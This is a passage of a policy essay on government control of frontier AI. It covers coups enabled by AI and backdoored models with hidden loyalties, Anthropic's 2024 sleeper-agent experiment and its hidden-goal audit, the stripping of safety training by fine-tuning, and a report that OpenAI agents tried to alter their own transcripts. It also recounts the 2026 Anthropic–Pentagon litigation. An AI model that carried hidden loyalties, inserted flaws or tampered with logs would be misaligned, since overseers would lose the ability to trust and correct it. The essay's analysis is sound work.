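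Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 dealing with this by checking the computing itself. Chips could save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training, while the developer keeps a record of how it trained the model. An inspector would compare the two and rerun short stretches of the training to check that the record was accurate. The inspector would also have to know where all the important chips were, because a developer could otherwise train a second model on hidden ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a site and report only whether it complied, which would protect trade and military secrets. They admit that this is speculative, and each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

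Verification also has to be fast. If the American lead is about seven months, Chinese cheating that went undetected for six months could use up nearly all of it. Methods that rely on finding large data centres may eventually stop working. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so there would be far more places to inspect.

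## Could government control concentrate too much power?

A ruler needs other people to carry out orders. Soldiers must surround the parliament, officials must sign the papers and engineers must keep the computers running, so an illegal order can fail if enough of them refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he did not. The soldiers moved slowly, 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

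An official's refusal to carry out an order can also alert the public. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line did fire the prosecutor, but the resignations caused so much anger that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

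Officials can check a government's power by refusing to carry out orders, but advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. If a plot needs 20 officers, and each independently has a 90% chance of going along, all 20 will go along only about 12% of the time. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all go along is about 59%. Real officers watch one another, so both refusal and obedience can spread, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out.

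A similar argument applies to taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, compares a heavily automated country to one that lives on oil. A government that gets its money from oil or AI instead of people's work has less reason to care what the people want. Some oil states have avoided this problem, including Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them. Norway's example suggests that a country should build its safeguards before it automates most of its economy.

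An AI model could be made to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a soldier because it would have no salary to lose and no fear of prison. Whether this would prevent abuse of power depends on who decides when the model refuses. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The pressure to automate is also strong. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that the 2025 US National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons.

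Governments can abuse much simpler AI too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that strengthen authoritarian rule in different kinds of state. These systems often share features such as huge combined databases and weak oversight. Those features also occur in democracies and do not require advanced AI. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone predicting one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why courts, elections and other means of correction fail.

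### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the Oxford research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one person, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems.

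The case of Yoon's soldiers illustrates the danger of AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him, and would then no longer need human supporters. A government role in AI development increases this danger if it speeds up the automation of the army and police under the president's command. Government rules could also reduce the danger by requiring any AI that the armed forces buy to refuse unlawful orders.

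An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the public or its buyer but secretly serves someone else. For example, the head of an AI project could build military robots that pass every security test and then join a coup. AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on to them.

Experiments suggest that parts of this are possible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

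Government testers could therefore reduce the risk of hidden loyalties in private models if companies gave them deep access. A secret government project would increase that risk because fewer outsiders could inspect its models.

Exclusive access lets a few people use far better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform the others. Its co-authors include Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper estimates that once AI matches expert AI researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading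 companies now employ.

For now, rivals usually catch up within months, so nobody keeps exclusive access for long. That could change if AI took over AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, if the historical returns to research held and no other bottleneck appeared. At that speed, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. They stress that the data are limited and that the need for experiments, computing power or physical production could slow progress.

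A national project would give whoever ran it exclusive access to its models. Even government testing can create a little exclusive access if officials get a model before other outsiders do. A regulator could reduce this by making the leading developer sell access to others. So a government could reduce all three risks by inspecting several developers, or worsen them by owning the only project.

### One Western project or several?

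Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how a single centralized project and the current system of several competing projects would affect racing, the security of model weights and the concentration of power. Although presented as a rough research note, it is one of the most careful comparisons available.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. The benefit would be smaller if regulation could slow the companies anyway. Competition also has some safety advantages, because rivals have a reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

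Centralizing AI development could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Putting all Western AI chips into one project could lengthen the American lead, but China might centralize its own work in response. The American project might also suffer from bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas. A government that set up the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment.

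Centralizing development in one project would give spies fewer organizations to break into, and the project could spend more on its defences and get more help from intelligence agencies. It would also be a more attractive target, and attacks might start before the defences were ready. If the project grew very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought thinks centralization would do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would try harder to steal them. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

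Forethought sees concentration of power as the clearest drawback of a single project. Such a project would have no Western rivals with the skill and motive to expose its abuses. It would have less commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also probably be closer to the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

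Limits on a government AI project could reduce these dangers. For example, the project could handle only safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, while private companies adapted and sold its models. The law could also forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a government can reverse such limits, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling its products to survive.

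Forethought concludes that centralization is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, and that anyone very confident in centralization should be less confident. It thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than whether the chosen arrangement is done well.

Someone could accept most of this analysis and still prefer one project. The note puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI with the wrong goals, below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a higher risk of dictatorship to reduce racing. The note also called it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of competition. Two years later, the United States still has no federal law that limits the pace of frontier development, so that assumption looks weaker. But a government that can't regulate several companies well would probably run a single project badly too.

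### Would the projects check one another?

Counting projects doesn't settle the question, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of abuse, meaning that someone tries to use it to seize power and succeeds unless a rival intervenes. If four projects do nothing to restrain each other, the chance of at least one abuse is 18.5% (1 − 0.95^4), compared with 5% for a single project.

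Now let the rivals stop some of the attempts:

| Arrangement | Chance of abuse per project | Chance of at least one abuse |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 5% | 5% |
| Four projects, no checks | 5% | 18.5% |
| Four projects, rivals stop half the attempts | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| Four projects, rivals stop three quarters | 1.25% | 4.9% |
| Four projects, rivals stop four fifths | 1% | 3.9% |

In this example, four projects are safer than one only if rivals stop about three quarters of the attempts, which would be difficult. There are some signs that outsiders can help. Hugging Face was the first to report the July break-in, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for bad behaviour. But noticing an attack on your own computers is much easier than finding a hidden loyalty in a rival's unreleased model, and nobody has measured how often rivals could stop a coup.

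The example probably understates the risk of a single project relative to four. It assumes the same 5% for every project, although a project without rivals would be more useful to anyone planning a coup. It also treats every abuse as equally bad. If each of the four projects held a quarter of the power, and harm rose in proportion to power, the expected harm would be the same with one project as with four, even without checks. That adjustment doesn't always apply, however, because a successful coup would be just as bad whichever project made it possible.

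It may also overstate how much protection four projects offer, because it treats them as independent. A president who could threaten all four companies with lost contracts or licences might bring them under control at once, and four companies would then offer little more protection than one.

A rival AI project may be able to expose a coup plot, but it can do little to stop another company's model from escaping during a test, and each extra project is another chance for such an accident. People who mainly fear losing control of AI therefore have more reason to want fewer projects, while people who mainly fear a coup have more reason to want several, provided that the projects are truly independent.

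### The danger from private companies

Power would still be concentrated in a few companies if the government stayed out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces. Market share is not political power, and customers can switch suppliers, but a fault or a hidden loyalty in one of these companies' models could affect thousands of organizations at once.

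Today, a president could probably use AI to become a dictator more easily than the chief executive of an AI company could. A president already has an army, a police force and tax revenue but needs people to obey him, and AI could replace those who are reluctant. A chief executive has none of these resources and would have to defeat the state or gain control of it. AI could supply the force he lacks, for example through hacking. But he has one advantage over the president, because he controls how the company trains its models and could make the systems he sells to the army secretly loyal to him.

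Outside inspection of AI companies therefore guards against coups as well as accidents. Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Rules could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. These rules would limit a company's lead without giving its systems to the president. They would also give more people access to powerful models, which could make theft and misuse more likely.

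Private companies can also sometimes restrain the government. Anthropic's refusal in its dispute with the Pentagon worked much like a soldier's refusal, whereas staff in a government laboratory would have had to refuse as individuals. This protection is limited because the Pentagon can look for another supplier, though that supplier might also refuse.

Government and company power could also combine. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow AI research at every company except one it favoured. That company would become a monopoly supplier that depended on the government for its position, and neither would have much reason to expose the other's abuses.

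Any of these abuses could affect people outside the United States. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI progress accelerates enough, the first project to build AGI could become something like a world government.

### Who could enforce safeguards against a president?

A safeguard against a president works only if someone he does not control can notice a violation and stop it. The American constitution provides several such checks, including Congress, the courts and the states, but most AI proposals leave enforcement to officials whom a president can fire.

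Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to obey the law. This would restore some of the protection that people provide when they refuse illegal orders. But someone must decide whose reading of the law the AI follows. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's legal interpretations as controlling. An AI under the same rule would carry out any order the president said was legal. It could follow court rulings instead, but judges often take months, and in a crisis there may be no ruling to follow.

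The restriction also has to survive retraining. In 2023 researchers removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo using ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing. Newer models may resist better, but someone who holds a model's weights can keep trying. A company that keeps the weights could refuse a president's request to remove the restriction, at least until he sued it, threatened its business or seized its computers. If the government held the weights, any refusal would have to come from the engineers told to do the retraining.

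AI could help Congress and the courts check the president if their systems were as good as his. Chan and colleagues favour buying AI tools for this purpose and giving citizens and civil society timely access too. The Congressional Budget Office is a good precedent. Congress created it in 1974, during a fight with Nixon over spending, so that it would not have to rely on the White House's figures.

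Congress could pay for its own AI and refuse to fund the president's if he interfered. This would work only if Congress could buy an equally good system from a supplier he does not control, which is another reason to avoid a single national project. Better advice from AI would not give Congress or the courts any physical force. The marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which is under the president. Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but conviction takes two thirds of the senators present, far more than the Democrats will have in the incoming Senate.

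*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes sharing control with a board of civilian technical experts, which would have binding authority under an act of Congress. Before training a model, using it inside the project or giving it wider permissions, developers would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that it was safe. Appointments could follow the rules of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party.

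Hastings-Woodhouse designed this board to prevent accidents, and her proposal does not cover the concentration of power. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe and have as little say as possible in its strategic use. It could approve a reliable system that a president then used to spy on his opponents. A board meant to prevent coups would also need a say in such uses.

Its members would also need protection from dismissal. In June 2025 Trump fired a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose independence Congress had tried to protect by law. The Supreme Court let him remove members of other independent bodies that year while their lawsuits continued. An alternative is to split the digital keys to the most powerful systems among institutions, so that no single institution can run them alone. The American military similarly requires two people to act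 together when handling nuclear weapons. That rule protects against rogue officers, but nobody can legally veto a president's order to launch.

Giving allies some control over frontier AI could limit the concentration of power, since an American president cannot fire foreign officials. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a project shared by the United States, its allies and companies could be less prone to misuse than one run by a single country or company.

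A permanent record of what people ask an AI to do, and what it does, would make abuse harder to hide. The record must be protected from tampering by both the users and the AI, since OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own transcripts during the Hugging Face attack. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a special inspector general for a government AGI project, in addition to the ordinary federal auditors. Inspectors general can demand agency records and issue subpoenas.

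Inspectors general are not well protected from a president. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. The law also lets the defence secretary stop some investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, as long as Congress is told. The Government Accountability Office is safer because it works for Congress, and a president cannot fire its head. Sending it copies of the logs automatically would be better than making it ask an agency for them, although it would need staff who understood both the technology and the classified material.

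**Protection for whistleblowers.** Staff are likely to see an abuse first, but they may lose their jobs if they report it. Existing law protects federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Such a danger can be hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. Hastings-Woodhouse would consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. For disputes inside the project, she recommends a formal process that must try to resolve the problem, with a representative to keep the employee anonymous. It is unclear whether current whistleblower law covers people who use internal channels.

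The main protection a whistleblower offers against a president is getting information to Congress in time for it to act. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies took the complaint seriously, and Congress received it after a delay. The complaint brought the matter into the open, and the House impeached Trump, but the Senate acquitted him. Two months after the acquittal, he fired the inspector general.

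*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests laws that automatically end the use of emergency AI systems, and independent boards that can withdraw permission sooner. With an automatic end date, a president's supporters in Congress can't extend the power just by doing nothing. The limit is much weaker if the president can renew the power himself, as presidents have done with the national emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979. The law would have to require a new vote in Congress for each renewal, and someone would still have to switch off the system if a president ignored the deadline.

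All these safeguards become harder to enforce as AI replaces the people who would enforce them. An automated agency has fewer potential whistleblowers, and a judge's order has little effect if the army's robots obey only the president. Congress could therefore keep a minimum number of people in jobs where the ability to refuse orders matters most, such as guarding the capital, arresting suspects and approving the use of weapons at home. It could enforce this through the annual defence budget, which a president needs to pay for the army. This would cost money and could make the armed forces slower, but most of these jobs are domestic, so the United States would lose little of its ability to fight other countries.

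## What happened when Washington used its powers in 2026?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work and from every business that sells to the military. In June it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its most capable models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone. No law gives the government general power over frontier models, so in both cases officials used laws that Congress had written for other purposes.

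### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it a two-year contract in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the military always banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. But Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude or stop a use that broke the terms, according to the fullest public account of the dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

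In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that can legally buy records of people's movements could use AI to turn them into a file on every American.

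The Pentagon answered that the law should limit what the military does and that a supplier should not add its own limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

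In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an airline that carries soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

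Agencies began to comply within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic test Claude for nuclear dangers, sent the company stop-work orders, though it is unclear whether these covered the safety tests. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders. The company estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

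The formal paperwork came after Hegseth's announcement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the supposed risk one business day later, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) reports in its appeal brief that it received a notice on 4 March but did not see the written determination until 19 March, ten days after it went to court.

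### Two laws about sabotage

Hegseth used two laws that let the government keep risky technology out of its systems. They look similar, but the differences in their wording turned out to matter:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of any federal agency |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | A person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
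| What it covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | A wider range of information technology |
| What the official must do first | Find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress why | Much the same, and also give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
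| Which court heard Anthropic's case | The federal district court in northern California | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Congress passed the first law because it feared that a foreign intelligence service or another enemy might slip malicious code into military computers. The law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts, but not from other agencies' work, and the Pentagon cannot use it to forbid defence contractors to deal with the supplier on unrelated business. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

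### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by any lawful means (Lin, 2026). Her final ruling, on 27 August, was mostly in Anthropic's favour.

Anthropic's main claim was that the government had punished it for its speech. To succeed, the company had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions anyway.

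The first two points were easy to establish, because the limits on military AI are a matter of public concern and the government did not dispute that its actions would discourage speech. For the third, Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. In his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute became public, although the military's terms had included the two bans for two years.

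The government said it would have acted even if Anthropic had refused quietly. But its officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding flaws in software.

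The evidence for the government's specific fears was also thin:

| What the government alleged | What the California record showed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation | Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped this claim |
| Anthropic could hide a flaw in a future version | This is possible in theory, as it is for other AI suppliers. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and the Pentagon decides when to install it |
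| Anthropic wanted a role in approving military operations | Michael said Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call it for permission if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Nothing else in the record supported the claim |
| An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation | An unnamed executive had made a comment to a software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection |
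| Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | It had, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem |

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, because arguing openly about a contract is very different from secretly sabotaging a computer system. Hegseth had also skipped two safeguards. He had declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing showed that he had considered any. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was trying to get Anthropic to sign a contract, had written it instead.

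Finally, Lin ruled that the government should have told Anthropic about its concerns and let it reply before acting. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake about switching off Claude in a single meeting. The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards, but Lin saw no emergency that justified acting first.

Anthropic did lose one of its main claims, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin decided that the company had not proved this. A future president might therefore be able to give a similar order for reasons unrelated to speech.

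### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, 2026).

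On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by a law firm that is critical of the ruling, gives the majority's reasons in some detail:

- **The definition.** The majority held that the words "otherwise manipulate" do not require malice. It distinguished the California ruling because the other law has different wording.
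- **The risk.** The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could change Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. For the majority it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply an altered update. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused.
- **Speech.** Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and the government had harmed it, but the majority found "no causal connection" between the two. In its view, Hegseth had acted because the negotiations failed.
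- **Fair process.** The war with Iran began within days of the dispute, so the majority accepted that Hegseth had to act quickly. It added that Anthropic did get to respond eventually and had not changed his mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and the third judge, Neomi Rao, who called Claude "a fundamental black box", were more worried that nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do.

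The worry about hidden flaws has some basis, because Pentagon tests could miss a flaw like the one that survived safety training in Anthropic's 2024 experiment. But any AI company could plant such a flaw, so excluding Anthropic protects the Pentagon only if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to plant one. The main evidence for that was Anthropic's public disagreement with the government.

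The two courts could both be right about the definition, because they were interpreting different laws, but their accounts of why Hegseth acted conflict. The failed negotiations were clearly part of the reason, and the D.C. Circuit had already named a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus in its April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But it is hard to believe that Anthropic's public criticism played no part, since Michael gave it as a reason in his memo. The California ruling therefore fits the documents better on this point.

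The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law could also apply to many other companies, because most software suppliers can change their products in an update. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would be a supply chain risk if it threatened to cut off a customer that did not pay. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review think the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions interfere with what an agency wants to do. An AI company that wants to sell to the Pentagon therefore has a strong reason not to set limits like Anthropic's.

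Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. Until the court rules otherwise, the second designation stays in force. Some defence contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in their government work, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. They can keep using it for unrelated business, so the designation is much narrower than the ban Hegseth announced on X.

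### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use, while Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected users. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards and misuse the models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

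The order barred foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad, from using the models. American export law already regulates sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the country. If a company in California shows such technology to an Indian engineer in its office, the law generally treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees, and it normally covers technical knowledge and source code, the human-readable form of a program.

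Someone using a model over the internet sends questions and gets answers but never receives the model itself. The Commerce Department has generally not treated the use of software on someone else's server as an export. The June order therefore seems to have gone well beyond the usual rule, and its exact legal basis is unclear.

Anthropic could not easily obey the order by blocking foreign countries, because that would have missed a Canadian student in Boston and cut off an American student in Toronto. An email address and a credit card don't prove citizenship, and many people use Claude through other companies' products. The order would also have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to improve the safeguards. Anthropic announced that it would disable both models for all customers, as *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta,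 2026) reported the next day.

The order made no exception for allies, so even a British bank lost access. In late June the government let federal agencies and more than 100 companies based in the United States use Mythos again, but users in allied countries had to wait longer. Anthropic had launched Mythos in April partly to help defenders repair important software. The order may have kept the models from attackers, but it also cut off defenders abroad.

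The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic announced several commitments:

- It would give federal officials its frontier models to test before release.
- It would assign teams of its own researchers to work on the government's concerns.
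- It would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a failure of safeguards is, and on a shared plan for responding to one.

Bove presents these as part of a truce, and it is unclear which of them the government demanded. They mostly concern future models and failures. Lutnick's statement doesn't establish that Anthropic had fixed the original weakness, or that the weakness was serious enough to justify the order.

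The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The request had no legal force, so OpenAI could in principle have refused. But after what happened to Fable, any company may suspect that refusing will lead to an order. A request also gives a company less to challenge in court, so informal pressure can be harder for courts to check than a formal ban.

### What the cases show about federal power

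Washington can act against an AI company very quickly. In both cases its orders had large effects within a day or two, but the courts were much slower. Lin took 27 days from Trump's announcement to suspend the first set of measures and exactly six months to issue a final ruling. The export controls ended before a court could have fully judged them. Speed is valuable if a model is helping someone attack hospitals, but it also means an unjustified order can do most of its damage before a judge sees it.

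The Pentagon's evidence was poor, and its main technical fear turned out to be wrong. In the export case, the government kept most of its evidence secret, so outsiders can't judge how bad the weakness was. It had a decent reason for secrecy, since a full explanation could have taught people how to exploit the weakness. But officials could have shown the evidence privately to a judge or to independent experts with security clearances, and there is no public sign that they did.

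Companies also have fewer legal protections against export controls than against most other federal orders. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual rules on how agencies must explain their actions and how courts review them. A company can still challenge an export control as unconstitutional, but generally not just because the government's reasons were bad. Lin was able to rule against the Pentagon's designation on that ground. If officials can restrict a model under export law, they therefore have a reason to choose it over laws that would require them to explain their decisions.

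Both cases also suggest that officials needed better technical advice. Nobody corrected the claim that Anthropic could access the Pentagon's systems until the company sued. The export order was meant to keep foreigners from using the models, but it also cut off Americans, including federal agencies. Perhaps officials expected that and thought it acceptable. If they didn't expect it, any engineer who runs a large online service could have warned them.

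It is much less certain that the government was retaliating against Anthropic in June. One court found unlawful retaliation in the Pentagon case and another rejected that claim for the related designation, but no court has found that the export order was retaliatory. The government disabled Anthropic's best models three and a half months after clashing with the company, which is grounds for suspicion, though a real weakness in the safeguards would explain the order just as well. The government ended the order quickly once Anthropic promised closer cooperation, which is consistent with a real safety concern but also with an attempt to pressure the company to comply.

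### Necessary power or arbitrary power?

The government's supporters can argue that elected officials have to make these decisions. A commander in a war can't depend on a supplier's view of which lawful operations are acceptable, and nobody voted for Amodei. This holds even if his limits were wise, because the next supplier's might not be. A government also can't wait for a long trial if it believes that a model already on sale could help an enemy. Amodei accepts part of this argument, since he wants the government to be able to block some dangerous models.

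That is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, which Lin never prevented, but not for telling the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude or telling private companies whom they may trade with. The government replied that ending its own contracts would not keep Anthropic out of other companies' work for the military. Lin pointed out that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has formally excluded after a fair procedure. A narrower order could have met the military need.

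Critics see the same events as proof that broad powers invite abuse. In one meeting, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. The government then argued in court that the company might sabotage its models, even as other officials were arranging to use them. In June the government took down two models without publishing a standard that they had failed. Other companies couldn't tell how to avoid the same treatment, except by staying on good terms with the administration.

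This criticism is stronger for the Pentagon case, where the government had a legal way to get what it said it needed and chose a much harsher one. The June order is harder to judge because it concerned the kind of danger that calls for a public authority. Amodei had declined to withdraw Fable when officials asked, and no insurer, private auditor or foreign government could have made him withdraw it worldwide within a day. If the weakness was as serious as officials feared, the order is good evidence that Washington needs some power to stop a model. If the weakness was minor, the government disrupted customers around the world and cut allied defenders off from a useful tool for little benefit. A public test with a known threshold would have made it easier to tell how serious the weakness was.

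## Could AI companies capture the government?

Anthropic's disputes with the government were about officials trying to control a company. Companies also attempt the reverse, and opponents of a stronger federal role often warn that the AI industry would end up running its own regulator. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

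*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Lobbying is therefore capture only when it moves policy away from what serves the public and toward what serves the companies. Talking officials out of a useless form doesn't qualify, and neither does a bad law that companies had no part in.

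That test is hard to apply, because nobody can observe the policy that officials would have chosen without the companies' influence. People also disagree about what serves the public. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Some accusations of capture are therefore ordinary policy disagreements, and companies also make such accusations when it serves their interests.

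AI has the features that make capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, resources concentrated in a few companies, and an industry that knows much more than its regulator. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to the people who have it, and most of those people work for the companies.

### How influence reaches officials

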